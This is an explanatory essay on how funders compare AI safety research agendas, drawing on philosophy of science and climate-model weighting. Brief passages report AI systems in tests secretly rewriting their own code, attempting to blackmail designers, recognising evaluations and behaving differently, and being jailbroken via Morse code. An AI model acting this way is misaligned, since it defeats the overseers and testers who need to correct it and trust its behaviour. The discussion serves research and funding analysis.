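# How AI safety research agendas are compared and prioritised without a single agreed framework

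## What is being compared, and why the field has no common measure

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The harm might come from people who use an AI system for crime or war, from a system that malfunctions, or from one that escapes human control. AI companies, universities, government institutes and charities do this research, and outside the companies a fairly small number of foundations and public bodies fund much of it. These funders have a hard time choosing between proposals because applicants disagree about the danger itself, and two good proposals may address different questions.

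A *research agenda* is a sustained line of work with its own questions, methods and reasons for expecting to reduce harm from AI. A *proposal* is a specific request for money or time, usually within one agenda, such as two years' salaries for a team that will build a test of hacking ability. Both rest on a *model of the problem*, a set of assumptions about how AI could cause serious harm and what would prevent it. (Here "model" means these assumptions, and the software is called an "AI system".) The *theory of change* is the stated chain of steps from a research result to less harm. For example, the team might build the hacking test, a company might apply it before release and find that the system scores above an agreed threshold, and the company might then delay the release until it has better safeguards. A reviewer who doubts that companies will delay a release may put the value of the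 test near zero, however well the team builds it.

Research agendas don't have clear boundaries. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field by the consultancy Arb Research, treats an agenda as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations. These may share methods, aims or only a circle of collaborators. The work on "circuits" at the AI company Anthropic is at one extreme and is very coherent. "Iterative alignment", the routine tuning of AI systems by the companies that make them, is at the other. It has no leader and, by Arb's rough estimate, occupies more than 500 full-time staff. A reviewer comparing two agendas may therefore be comparing a coherent programme with a loose label.

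### Four agendas

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI system can do something harmful, such as help a novice make a pathogen, break into a computer network or copy itself to new machines. Some use questions or simulated tasks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also describes "uplift studies", which measure how much an AI system helps people by comparing those who have it with those who do not. The rationale is that companies and regulators who know when a capability has arrived will know which safeguards they already need. This assumes that testing reveals the capability before it causes damage in the real world, and that someone with authority acts on the result.

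Interpretability researchers study the inside of an AI system. In the ambitious version, they break a neural network into components, describe what each one computes, and test the description by changing the component and observing the output. With a full "circuit diagram", they could predict how the system would act in untested situations, and perhaps find and alter a dangerous goal. Researchers in a more modest branch, pragmatic interpretability, don't seek the full diagram and instead build detectors for particular problems that need little computation to run. Both branches depend on safety-relevant features having a recognisable form inside the network. The ambitious branch also depends on the much stronger condition that the whole network can be divided into parts people can understand.

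Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems when people can no longer check the work themselves because the proof is too long or the code too intricate. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable system provides the training signal for a more capable one, and experimenters track where this stops working as the capability gap widens. A group at MIT has proposed a way to quantify how reliable such supervision is when one layer oversees the next. The agenda assumes that true claims are in fact easier to defend and that errors do not accumulate from layer to layer. Even in the theory of change that Arb Research records for debate, this kind of help is necessary but probably not sufficient.

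The mathematical theory of learning and agency is the furthest from today's products. Vanessa Kosoy, for instance, seeks one mathematical account of intelligent agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people would want. The account would define what it means for two such agents to be aligned and give a formal list of conditions for a training process to meet. Researchers in the neighbouring field of agent foundations look for impossibility results and necessary conditions that hold whatever a system is made of. These researchers are betting that such general results exist and that engineers could design systems around them.

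Researchers working on these agendas report progress as different kinds of results: a test score, a verified circuit, the accuracy of a weak judge, or a theorem. Funders could compare all of these by how much they are expected to reduce harm if they agreed on how the harm would come about.

### What the researchers disagree about

Researchers can study dangerous failures now and correct course if mild forms appear in today's systems, but experiments on current systems may teach little if the failures appear only in far more capable ones. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a statement by the field's largest funder, cites AI systems that secretly rewrote their own code or tried to blackmail their designers, all in artificial tests. Critics whom Arb Research cites reply that such scenarios are contrived and that researchers read human traits into systems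 that are role-playing. Reviewers can therefore read the same result as an early warning or as an artefact of the test. Opinion has since shifted towards the first reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early sign of worse failures. No one yet knows whether the failures of much stronger systems will resemble those now on record.

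A system may also pass every test despite already having a flaw. Song and colleagues describe a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. They judged that the tests of 2025 could not rule out a given harmful capability. A year later, testers also faced "evaluation awareness", the ability of some systems to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often stated that it was being evaluated. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the system's alignment. A reviewer persuaded by these findings will give less weight to proposals for more behavioural tests and more to interpretability, which does not depend on outward behaviour alone. Another reviewer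 may think the remedy is better tests, with fewer cues that the system is being tested, and fund the proposals that the first reviewer rejected.

The value of some agendas also depends on how long present architectures last. Interpretability tools work on neural networks that run as linear algebra on graphics chips. One agenda in Arb's survey is motivated by the worry that methods for reading and steering a network's internal activity will not carry over if later systems run on something else, such as brain-like hardware. OpenAI gave a related reason in February 2026 for putting $7.5 million into outside research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company wanted work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". Mathematical theory depends less on the architecture, but a theorem about all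 learning agents may be of no practical use for the particular system a company releases.

People also differ over whether misuse or loss of control deserves more attention. Arb Research leaves misuse out of its survey, along with security and policy. Bengio and colleagues give it prominence, noting that AI systems whose weights anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and that users can remove their safeguards. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 33 governments, which found that some experts think loss of control is implausible within the next several years and others think it likely. Which risk someone worries about affects how all four agendas compare. Someone who fears terrorists would highly value a test of whether an AI system can help make biological weapons, but would see little value in debate between AI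 systems, since a terrorist would not use it. Someone who fears the systems themselves may rank the two the other way round.

The four disputes are at least partly independent. Even if each had only two possible answers, reviewers could hold sixteen different models of the problem before assigning any probabilities.

### What "preparadigmatic" means

The usual word for this condition comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" for what the members of a mature science share, namely concrete achievements that serve as patterns for further work and a common view of which problems deserve attention and what counts as a solution. Scientists who share a paradigm can get on with solving puzzles, while those without one form schools that each rebuild the subject from their own foundations.

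One of Kuhn's examples was the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters took attraction and the generation of charge by friction as the basic phenomena and treated repulsion as a side effect. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Still others thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, and had trouble explaining some attractions and repulsions. Each school could explain its favourite experiments. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained nearly all the schools' experiments, and it eventually gave most electrical researchers a common framework.

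People who call AI safety preparadigmatic mean that its researchers have not agreed on what the problem is, let alone how to attack it. The field's central term, "alignment", has many definitions in the literature. Song and colleagues note that some of these are incompatible, and they provide their own glossary but say they don't claim it is better than the alternatives. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists core problems that agendas might solve, but presents them as belonging to "one particular view of the field". Twenty-four agendas relate to the difficulty of specifying human values, and six to the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification. Arb Research also changed how it classifies the field between 2024 and 2025. It replaced a top-level division between control and understanding with one between "black-box" methods, which work on a system's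 behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which look inside the system.

Some researchers object even to "preparadigmatic", since the prefix suggests that a paradigm is coming. They prefer "non-paradigmatic" because they think nobody may ever establish definitively what the problem is, and so the field may never converge. Their view has some merit. Unlike electricity, which stayed the same while the schools argued about it, AI systems change from year to year, and the ones that cause most concern do not yet exist. Having groups with different views of the danger may also be useful, because together they will make progress on more kinds of failure, but this does not help a funder who can support only a few of them.

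The nearest thing to a common position is the Singapore Consensus. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of competing AI companies and of American and Chinese universities, met and agreed on a list of research priorities under three headings: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The document includes all four of the agendas above but does not rank them. The organisers began with a synthesis of earlier agendas and revised it through several rounds of comment, a process better suited to including items than to ranking them.

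In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues go somewhat further by adding a fourth heading, societal resilience, and singling out three needs as critical after the events of the preceding year: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight systems safe, and finding methods that still work on systems that resist oversight. However, they do not rank these needs, which together draw on all four headings.

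### The size of the choice

Arb Research counts about 70 agendas. The number depends on how its surveyors split and merged agendas as they worked, and they spent only about two hours on each entry. It is also too low for a funder whose remit includes misuse or policy. The survey links to about 800 papers and other items, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Part of that rise comes from a more thorough search, and Arb estimates that the field itself is growing by around 20 per cent a year.

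Funding is growing faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, covers thirteen philanthropic funders. The six that expect to give the most in 2026 differ in what they think the problem is.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn (all catastrophic risks) | Technical safety, security, training of researchers |
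| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Biological and cyber resilience, safety of AI systems, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Advice to large donors, alongside its own funds |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse, welfare of AI systems, cooperation between advanced systems |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Safety capacity in Asia and Europe, international cooperation |
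| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Extinction-level risk, including efforts to restrict AI |

All thirteen rows add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but neither total is very reliable. Many of the entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is not for AI alone. Coefficient's 2025 figure is also uncertain. The table lists $409 million, but Coefficient has since reported $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and its public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund. By any of these figures, Coefficient supplied 67 to 72 per cent of the philanthropic money that Manifund records for 2025.

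Public money is often combined with private money. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026). The first grants went to 60 projects in 8 countries, and individual awards are typically between £50,000 and £1 million.

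Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. It was arguing for more donors at the time, but the gap is still wide despite the growth in safety funding since then. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies would also cut safety budgets.

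As long as one funder provides such a large share of the money, its model of the problem has more influence than anyone else's. Coefficient Giving concedes that it has blind spots. It was slow to act on the view that advances in AI had raised the returns to technical safety work, while the much smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making independent grants in that area.

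## Whether partial models can be ranked at all

A funder who cannot pay for every proposal must choose between them, and so must decide how far to rely on the model of the problem behind each one. These are *partial models*, which represent some features of the problem, fit some cases well, and are wrong about others or don't cover them. A model in which the main danger is terrorists with AI tools, for example, leaves out systems that hide their abilities from testers. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about whether theories and models of this kind can be ranked, mostly using examples from astronomy, chemistry and biology. Their answers depend a good deal on what the ranking is for.

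### Kuhn's five values

Thomas Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that proof cannot settle a choice between rival theories, and that historians will find no point at which resisting a new theory becomes unscientific. Some philosophers took him to mean that scientists choose theories by "mob psychology". In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn called this a total misunderstanding and set out what he thought scientists share.

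Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory. It is accurate, meaning that its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations. It is consistent, both with itself and with accepted theories in related fields. It has broad scope, covering more than the facts it was first designed to explain. It is simple, bringing order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected. It is fruitful, leading scientists to new phenomena or to relationships they had overlooked. Kuhn accepted the traditional view that these criteria are vital to theory choice, but added that scientists who share all five can still choose differently, because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria often conflict.

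Both difficulties arose in the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, so accuracy did not settle the choice. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which relied on a stationary earth to explain falling stones and water pumps. Copernicus's was simpler only in that it explained the broad pattern of the planets' motion with one circle per planet, where Ptolemy's needed two. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system.

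In chemistry, two rival theories were each more accurate about different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in reactions. The older phlogiston theory, which held that burning bodies release a special substance, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist had to decide which facts mattered more, and Kuhn thought chemists could differ about this without breaking any rule.

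Kuhn's values therefore give a ranking only in some cases. If one theory is at least as good as its rival on all five and better on one, it ranks higher. Otherwise two careful people can put them in opposite orders. The model behind dangerous-capability evaluations has the advantage in accuracy, since it concerns abilities that researchers can already measure. The model behind the mathematical theory of agency has the wider scope, because it is supposed to cover systems that nobody has built. A reviewer has to decide which advantage counts for more, and the five values don't contain the answer. (Samir Okasha has argued from Arrow's theorem about voting that no reasonable formula could supply it either, an argument that Marcoci and Nguyen examine in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*.)

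Some philosophers think Kuhn conceded too much to subjectivity. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to the word "values" because it suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely. Two people can hold contradictory values without either being wrong, which isn't possible when they contradict each other about a fact. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, complains that Kuhn gave his values no grounding in knowledge, and argues that good methodological norms are reliable ways of reaching the truth. So if someone prefers a simple account of AI risk, reviewers can fairly ask why simple accounts would be right more often in this field. But Sankey also grants that scientists must judge which norms are relevant to a case and how much each one matters, so his view, like Kuhn's, doesn't produce an automatic ranking.

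### What incommensurability rules out

Kuhn had also called rival paradigms *incommensurable*, meaning that they lack a common measure or vocabulary that would settle a comparison point by point. Paul Feyerabend introduced the word in the same year and drew more radical conclusions from it. The term comes from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Anyone can still see that the diagonal is longer and calculate its ratio to the side, about 1.414, to as many decimal places as they like.

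In 1962 Kuhn described several obstacles to comparing paradigms. People in different paradigms disagree about which problems a theory must solve, use the same words in different senses, and learn through their training to see different things in the same situation. Ptolemy's followers, for instance, counted the sun as a planet and the earth as something else, and Copernicus's followers did the reverse, so the sentence "all planets move" meant different things to them. Kuhn later narrowed his claim to one about language, calling two theories incommensurable if no language exists into which both can be translated without loss. But he thought that most of the terms they share keep their meanings, and that scientists can use these terms to compare the theories. Scientists can also learn the other side's vocabulary, as people learn a foreign language without being able to translate every word.

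AI safety has the same problem with "alignment". One team might call a system aligned when it does what its user intends, and another when it has no goals that conflict with human interests. Neither team could then rely on the other's finding that a system is "more aligned". Both would still understand a report that a system switched off its monitoring software in 12 of 100 trials, and both could say in advance how many they expected. Because of incommensurability, reviewers cannot have a score sheet on which every entry means the same thing to all of them, but they can still compare predictions that both sides can state, as well as costs and the competence of the applicants.

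People may be too quick to call partial models incommensurable. Whether loss of control is plausible within the next several years is an ordinary question about the future, and experts who disagree about it mostly understand each other. Their disagreement may last as long as one between incommensurable models, but more evidence could in principle settle it.

### Levins's trade-off

Kuhn wrote about theories that compete to explain the same facts, but scientists often use several models side by side, knowing that each is false in some respect. The ecologist Richard Levins defended this practice in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) because biologists could not hope to put everything they knew into one model. A faithful model of several species evolving in a changing environment might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with hundreds of parameters,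 some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Computers could not solve the equations, and even if they could, nobody would understand the result.

Biologists therefore simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at the same time. Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few things that matter in the short run for one population and make exact predictions about it. Researchers from physics tend to give up realism. Their general equations for predators and prey omit time lags and the animals' physical condition, and they hope the errors will largely cancel out. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They drew curves that specified only whether a quantity rose or fell, and their conclusions were inequalities, such as a difference between tropical and temperate species without an estimate of its size.

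Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a model can sometimes improve in all three respects at once. One of their examples starts with the equation d*N*/d*t* = *rN*, which describes a population of size *N* growing without limit at rate *r*. Adding a term gives d*N*/d*t* = *rN* + *aN*², which contains the old equation as the special case *a* = 0, so it seems more general as well as more realistic.

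Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered with a diagram in which each model is a point on a graph whose axes measure two virtues, such as generality and realism. A poor model lies near the origin, and almost any change improves it in both respects. As the model gets better, fewer such changes remain, until it reaches a boundary where more of one virtue means less of the other. An example in which everything improves at once shows only that the original model was some way from the boundary. Levins also denied that zero is just another value of *a*. He argued that a biologist who adds a factor must look for it and think about it in every case, and that having no predators is not a special case of having them. Jay Odenbaugh defends Levins on this point in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003). A later paper, *The Experiment-Applicability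 Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, uses three case studies to argue that a related trade-off has no fixed limit and that the best way to handle it depends heavily on context.

If Levins is right, reviewers can reject a model when another is better in every respect, but they cannot rank the remaining models until they decide which virtue they need most. He also held that nobody can rank models "as such" even for realism, because realism depends on the question. The statement that plants need nutrients is general and realistic. A model that includes only zinc and magnesium is more detailed but less realistic, because it implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter. Similarly, a model of AI risk that describes two routes to a biological weapon in detail and omits the others may mislead a funder more than one that only assumes such routes exist.

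### Conclusions that several false models share

Levins proposed that biologists study a problem with several models, each with different simplifications, and look for conclusions that follow from all of them. He called such a conclusion a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, he studied species in an uncertain environment using a model with two distinct habitats, a second with a continuous range of environments, and a third with a single gene in two variants. In all three, uncertainty led a species to evolve a broader niche, meaning that it used a wider range of conditions. The claim that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations was not robust, because it follows from the standard equation for limited growth, but adding a term for predation can reverse it.

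Let *C* be the assumptions that all the models share, let *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on be the assumptions in which they differ, and let *R* be the result. If *C* implies *R* when combined with each possible alternative *V*, then *C* implies *R* on its own. In practice nobody can list every alternative, but a biologist can be more confident that *R* depends only on *C* when the alternatives cover a wide range. Orzack and Sober had pointed out that agreement between false models does not make a result true, and Levins accepted that *C* itself still needs support from observation. Michael Weisberg, in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), interprets the 1966 article as mainly an attempt to justify using many idealised models.

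William Wimsatt extended the idea to science in general in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He recommended trusting what people can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways, but warned that the independence is often an illusion. For example, most mathematical models of group selection, the process by which some groups of organisms outlast others, had led biologists to conclude that it was weak. Michael Wade then showed that the models gave the same result because they shared mistaken simplifying assumptions that were unfavourable to group selection. In his experiments with flour beetles, the effect was large.

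A funder can use robustness to judge some proposals without first ranking the models of the problem. For example, better security around the computers that store an AI system makes it harder for criminals to steal the system and for the system to copy itself elsewhere, so someone worried about misuse and someone worried about loss of control can both support it. However, a proposal that is useful under every model may not be the best choice under any of them. Reviewers who trained in the same few places and read the same papers may also agree for the same reason that Wade's predecessors did.

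### Local laws and perspectives

Nancy Cartwright has given a more radical reason to expect only partial models. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argues that scientific laws hold where conditions are right, usually inside an arrangement that shields a few causes from all the others, such as a laboratory apparatus or the solar system. She borrows an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a banknote across a city square. No model in mechanics predicts where it will land. Most physicists would reply that mechanics governs the banknote too and the calculation is merely too hard. Cartwright thinks this is a matter of faith, since the successes of mechanics come from situations that fit its models.

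On Cartwright's view, a ranking holds only in the domain where the models have been tested. This is awkward for AI safety, because much of the evidence comes from artificial tests, while the decisions concern systems in ordinary use. Even a reader who rejects her metaphysics can accept the practical advice to ask for new evidence whenever a model is applied in a new setting.

Ronald Giere's *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) begins with colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor in the eye, and some have two. The two groups see the same tomatoes and leaves differently, and it would be odd to ask which of them sees the colours as they really are. Giere thinks that instruments and theories likewise respond to some aspects of the world and not to others, and that scientists use models that resemble the world in certain respects and to certain degrees. His view allows some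 comparisons, but no ranking from outside every perspective. People with three receptors can tell apart things that people with two cannot, and scientists who share a perspective can find that one model fits better than another.

Critics reply that perspectives sometimes contradict each other. Nuclear physicists have treated the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid to explain fission, and as a set of shells to explain why certain numbers of protons and neutrons are especially stable. A nucleus can hardly be both. This contradiction matters less to a funder than to a philosopher who wants to know what nuclei are, because physicists can still use each model for the task it suits. But a funder cannot assume that all conflicting models are complementary. For example, two groups cannot both be right if one believes that tests will reveal a dangerous ability in time and the other believes that they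 will not.

### Ranking for a stated purpose

Levins and Giere both held that a model's worth depends on its use. Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science who has written extensively about climate models, has developed this idea into an account of how to evaluate models. Parker (2024) explains in *Model Evaluation* that people may understand a model's quality as accurate and comprehensive representation, similarity in relevant respects, or fitness for purpose. *Adequacy for purpose* means judging a model by whether it serves a stated use, not by its overall closeness to the truth.

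An evaluator first states the model's purpose and what would count as achieving it. The purpose should be specific, such as "predict whether the sea will rise above a dangerous level at certain points on the coast in the next 48 hours" rather than "understand storms". The evaluator then describes what the model must represent, who will use it, how, and in what circumstances. These details matter because even a very accurate model can fail if it takes too long to run or is so complicated that its users cannot find the explanation they need.

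Parker defines a model as adequate for a purpose in a given type of use if and only if the purpose is very likely to be achieved in uses of that type. She also defines adequacy for a single occasion, which requires only success on that occasion. If a purpose allows degrees of success, the evaluator can list the levels from the least acceptable to the best. One model is fitter than another if it is adequate for a higher level.

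An evaluator can get this evidence by inspecting how the model was built, testing its components, or trying the whole model on a sample of the uses in question. Where such a trial is impossible, the evaluator can try the model on similar cases and allow for the differences. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues did this for a model that compares water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. The model had to be fast enough to run many times, so they accepted some inaccuracy as long as it could still rank the policies. Because they could not wait that long to check its results, they compared them with past lake levels, and asked experts and local interest groups whether the model's response to changes in the dikes was plausible.

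A change of purpose can reverse a ranking. California once tried an expedited method of assessing chemicals that took much less time than the standard method but made slightly more errors, in both directions. The standard method is better for judging a single chemical, but the faster one may be better for protecting people when many chemicals await assessment, because harmful products stay on sale in the meantime. Similar reversals occur in AI safety funding. The assumption that dangerous abilities show up in tests may be good enough for deciding what to check in a system due for release next month, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding what to fund for the next ten years if later systems are better at recognising tests. Parker's standard supports a ranking for each of these purposes but not an overall ranking.

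A critic can object that people dispute the purposes too. One donor wants to prevent human extinction, another wants to prevent terrorist attacks in the next five years, and a third cares most about a fair distribution of power. If the ranking depends on the purpose, Parker has only moved the disagreement from the models to the purposes. That is true, but the disagreement is easier to deal with there, because reviewers can find out whether they differ about aims or about facts, and a funder, unlike a scientific community, is entitled to decide what its own money is for. Some pairs of models will also rank in the same order for all the disputed purposes. When evaluators cannot tell whether a model is adequate for an ambitious purpose, Parker suggests trying a related and easier one. A climate model that cannot predict the future within fixed margins may still show what is possible. *Towards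 principled adequacy for purpose in choosing evaluation methods* extends her approach to the choice of methods, and finds that evaluators get better guidance if they consider the purpose together with the questions and values involved.

Ranking models by how adequate they are for a purpose works well for one funder but less well for a whole field. Nearly everyone in AI safety would accept "reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI" as a purpose, but nobody can test whether a model is adequate for it. Researchers can test models against more precise purposes, such as predicting which safeguards people will break this year, but they disagree about how important those purposes are.

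### How climate scientists weight their models

Climate scientists have had to turn these ideas into numbers. Research centres build simulations of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land, and an international project called CMIP compares their results under common conditions. Its third round included 23 models from 16 institutions. Researchers usually averaged such results with equal weight for each model, a practice that became known as "model democracy".

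Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy*, questioned this by describing a host deciding whether to put up a tent for tomorrow's garden party, who has a newspaper forecast, the opinion of the farmer next door, and a look at the sky. Few people would average the three, because they trust some sources more than others. They would also learn little from a second neighbour who had read the same newspaper. Climate models have the same problem because research centres share computer code and ideas, yet scientists had often treated agreement between models as if the models were independent.

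Reto Knutti and five co-authors later published a formula that corrects for both performance and dependence, in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (2017). In simplified notation, the weight *w* of a model is proportional to

exp(−*D*²/*a*²) ÷ [1 + Σ exp(−*S*²/*b*²)]

Here *D* is the distance between the model's results and the observations, *S* is the model's distance from another model, and the sum is over all the other models. The scientists choose the constants *a* and *b*, which set how heavily the formula penalises error and resemblance. A model far from the observations has a small numerator. A model with a near-copy has a denominator of about 2 instead of 1, so the pair shares roughly the weight of one model.

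Suppose that *a* = 1 and there are four models. Three are at a distance of 0.5 from the observations, and two of these are copies of each other. The fourth is at a distance of 1.5. Apart from the copies, the models are all very different from one another. Equal weighting would give each model 25 per cent. The formula gives about 47 per cent to the good model without a copy, 23 per cent to each of the copies, and 6 per cent to the poor model.

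The scientists still have to decide which observations to use to measure *D*. Knutti and several co-authors noted in earlier work that climate scientists agreed little about which measures separate good models from bad ones. They also worried that scientists were using the same data to build, evaluate and weight the models.

The sixth round of CMIP made the question urgent. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2020, Mark Zelinka and colleagues found that it ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C in 27 of the new models and exceeded 4.5°C in 10 of them. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which also considered physical theory, recent warming and ancient climates, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. For its projections of global temperature, it did not weight the models equally, and it combined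 the simulations with evidence from observed warming. Lukas Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 of the models by performance and independence. This lowered the average warming projected for the end of this century under very high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C.

In *Nature* in 2022, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned other researchers against averaging in the "hot" models without correction, though they didn't recommend discarding them. A model that warms too fast is a poor guide to when the world will reach 2°C, but it may still be useful for studying rainfall in a world that has warmed by that much.

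AI safety funders cannot copy this procedure. Climate models share basic physics, such as the conservation of energy, and produce values for the same quantities, such as temperature and rainfall, which scientists can compare with a long observed record. Models of the AI safety problem have no such common output, so nobody can calculate *D*. The record of serious failures is short, researchers dispute how to read it, and the systems that caused last year's incidents may already be out of use. Even in climate science, as Knutti has pointed out, scientists cannot build confidence in long-range projections by checking them repeatedly, as weather forecasters can. The tests are indirect, and scientists have to judge which are appropriate.

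The correction for dependence is easier to borrow, at least roughly. A reviewer can list the assumptions behind each proposal and count how many they share. A funder who backs five proposals has spread the money less widely than it seems if a change of architecture in the next AI systems would make all five fail.

### Believing a model and pursuing it

A funder can pay for work that depends on a model without believing the model. Philosophers call an idea *pursuit-worthy* if it deserves further work, whether or not anyone should believe it yet. Kepler's work on sun-centred astronomy is an example. Kuhn observed that if nobody had found reasons other than accuracy to choose a sun-centred astronomy, the improvements that made it more accurate would never have been made, and Copernicus's work might have been forgotten.

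Charles Sanders Peirce treated the choice of what to investigate as a problem in economics. In his *Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research* (1879), he asked how a scientist with limited money should divide it among measurements. He concluded that the last unit spent on each should bring the same gain in useful knowledge. He later applied the same thinking to hypotheses. A hypothesis may be worth testing early because it is probable, because the test requires few resources, or because the result would help answer other questions. An unlikely hypothesis may therefore deserve to go first if someone can refute it in an afternoon.

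In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes by how they develop over time. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members do not give up, and a belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Because a degenerating programme might recover, Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with one as long as they were honest about the risk, but he thought research foundations should refuse to fund such work. His test is hard to apply to AI safety because it requires a history, and many agendas are only a few years old.

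In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan explicitly separated belief from pursuit. He argued that scientists should prefer the research tradition that has solved the most important problems in the "context of acceptance". In the "context of pursuit", they may reasonably work on one that is solving problems faster, even if its total is still small. Chemists, for example, had good grounds to develop John Dalton's atomic theory while its rivals had more successes. A scientist may even work in two traditions that contradict each other, which would be irrational if it required believing both.

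More recent accounts try to judge promise at an earlier stage. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit* (2014), ask whether a young theory could grow into a coherent body of knowledge. They assess its consistency, its explanatory power and the connections between its claims, though less strictly than they would for an established theory. They also require a programme, meaning that researchers should have some idea of how to develop the theory and deal with its problems. Rune Nyrup, in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* (2015), builds on Peirce to argue that explanatory power is primarily a reason to investigate a hypothesis, because so much would follow if it were right. Many philosophers hold that a good explanation is more likely to be true, but they struggle to say why.

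Comparing proposals by expected benefit can favour one that relies on a model the funder thinks is probably false, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that AI systems will soon conceal dangerous goals from every behavioural test. One proposal would build a detector that looks inside the system. If the systems do conceal such goals, the detector has a 20 per cent chance of preventing 100 units of harm, and otherwise it is useless. Its expected benefit is 0.15 × 0.20 × 100, or 3 units. A second proposal, at the same price, would add another behavioural test to the many that exist. This test is useful only if the systems don't conceal their goals from every test, which the funder thinks is 85 per cent likely, but even then it has only a 2 per cent chance of preventing the same harm, because other teams already do similar work. Its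 expected benefit is 0.85 × 0.02 × 100, or 1.7 units, so the funder should choose the detector.

Work on a false model can also produce something true. Sadi Carnot found the upper limit on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824, while he still thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Physicists later rejected caloric but kept Carnot's limit. Levins thought that models should be judged by whether they lead to good testable hypotheses about important problems, and that scientists usually outgrow a model when their questions change.

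This doesn't make every idea worth funding. A cheap test or a large payoff only helps if the idea has some chance of being right and the researchers know what to do next. The argument also leaves out the risk that people may act on the result, which matters more in AI safety than it did in Carnot's physics. A funder can reasonably pay for a detector if the model behind it has a 15 per cent chance of being right, but a company needs much better grounds for believing that model before it releases a system because the detector found nothing.

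## Setting out each proposal's assumptions

Before a funder can judge whether a model of the problem is adequate for a purpose, someone has to write the model down. Applicants seldom do this in full. They usually describe the planned work in detail and cover the danger in a paragraph or two. The practical remedy is to restate every proposal in one form, with answers to the same six questions:

1. Which harm does the proposal address?
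2. What does it assume about AI systems?
3. What result would the work produce?
4. Who would use the result, and for what decision?
5. Under which models of the problem would the result be worthless?
6. What finding should lower the proposal's standing?

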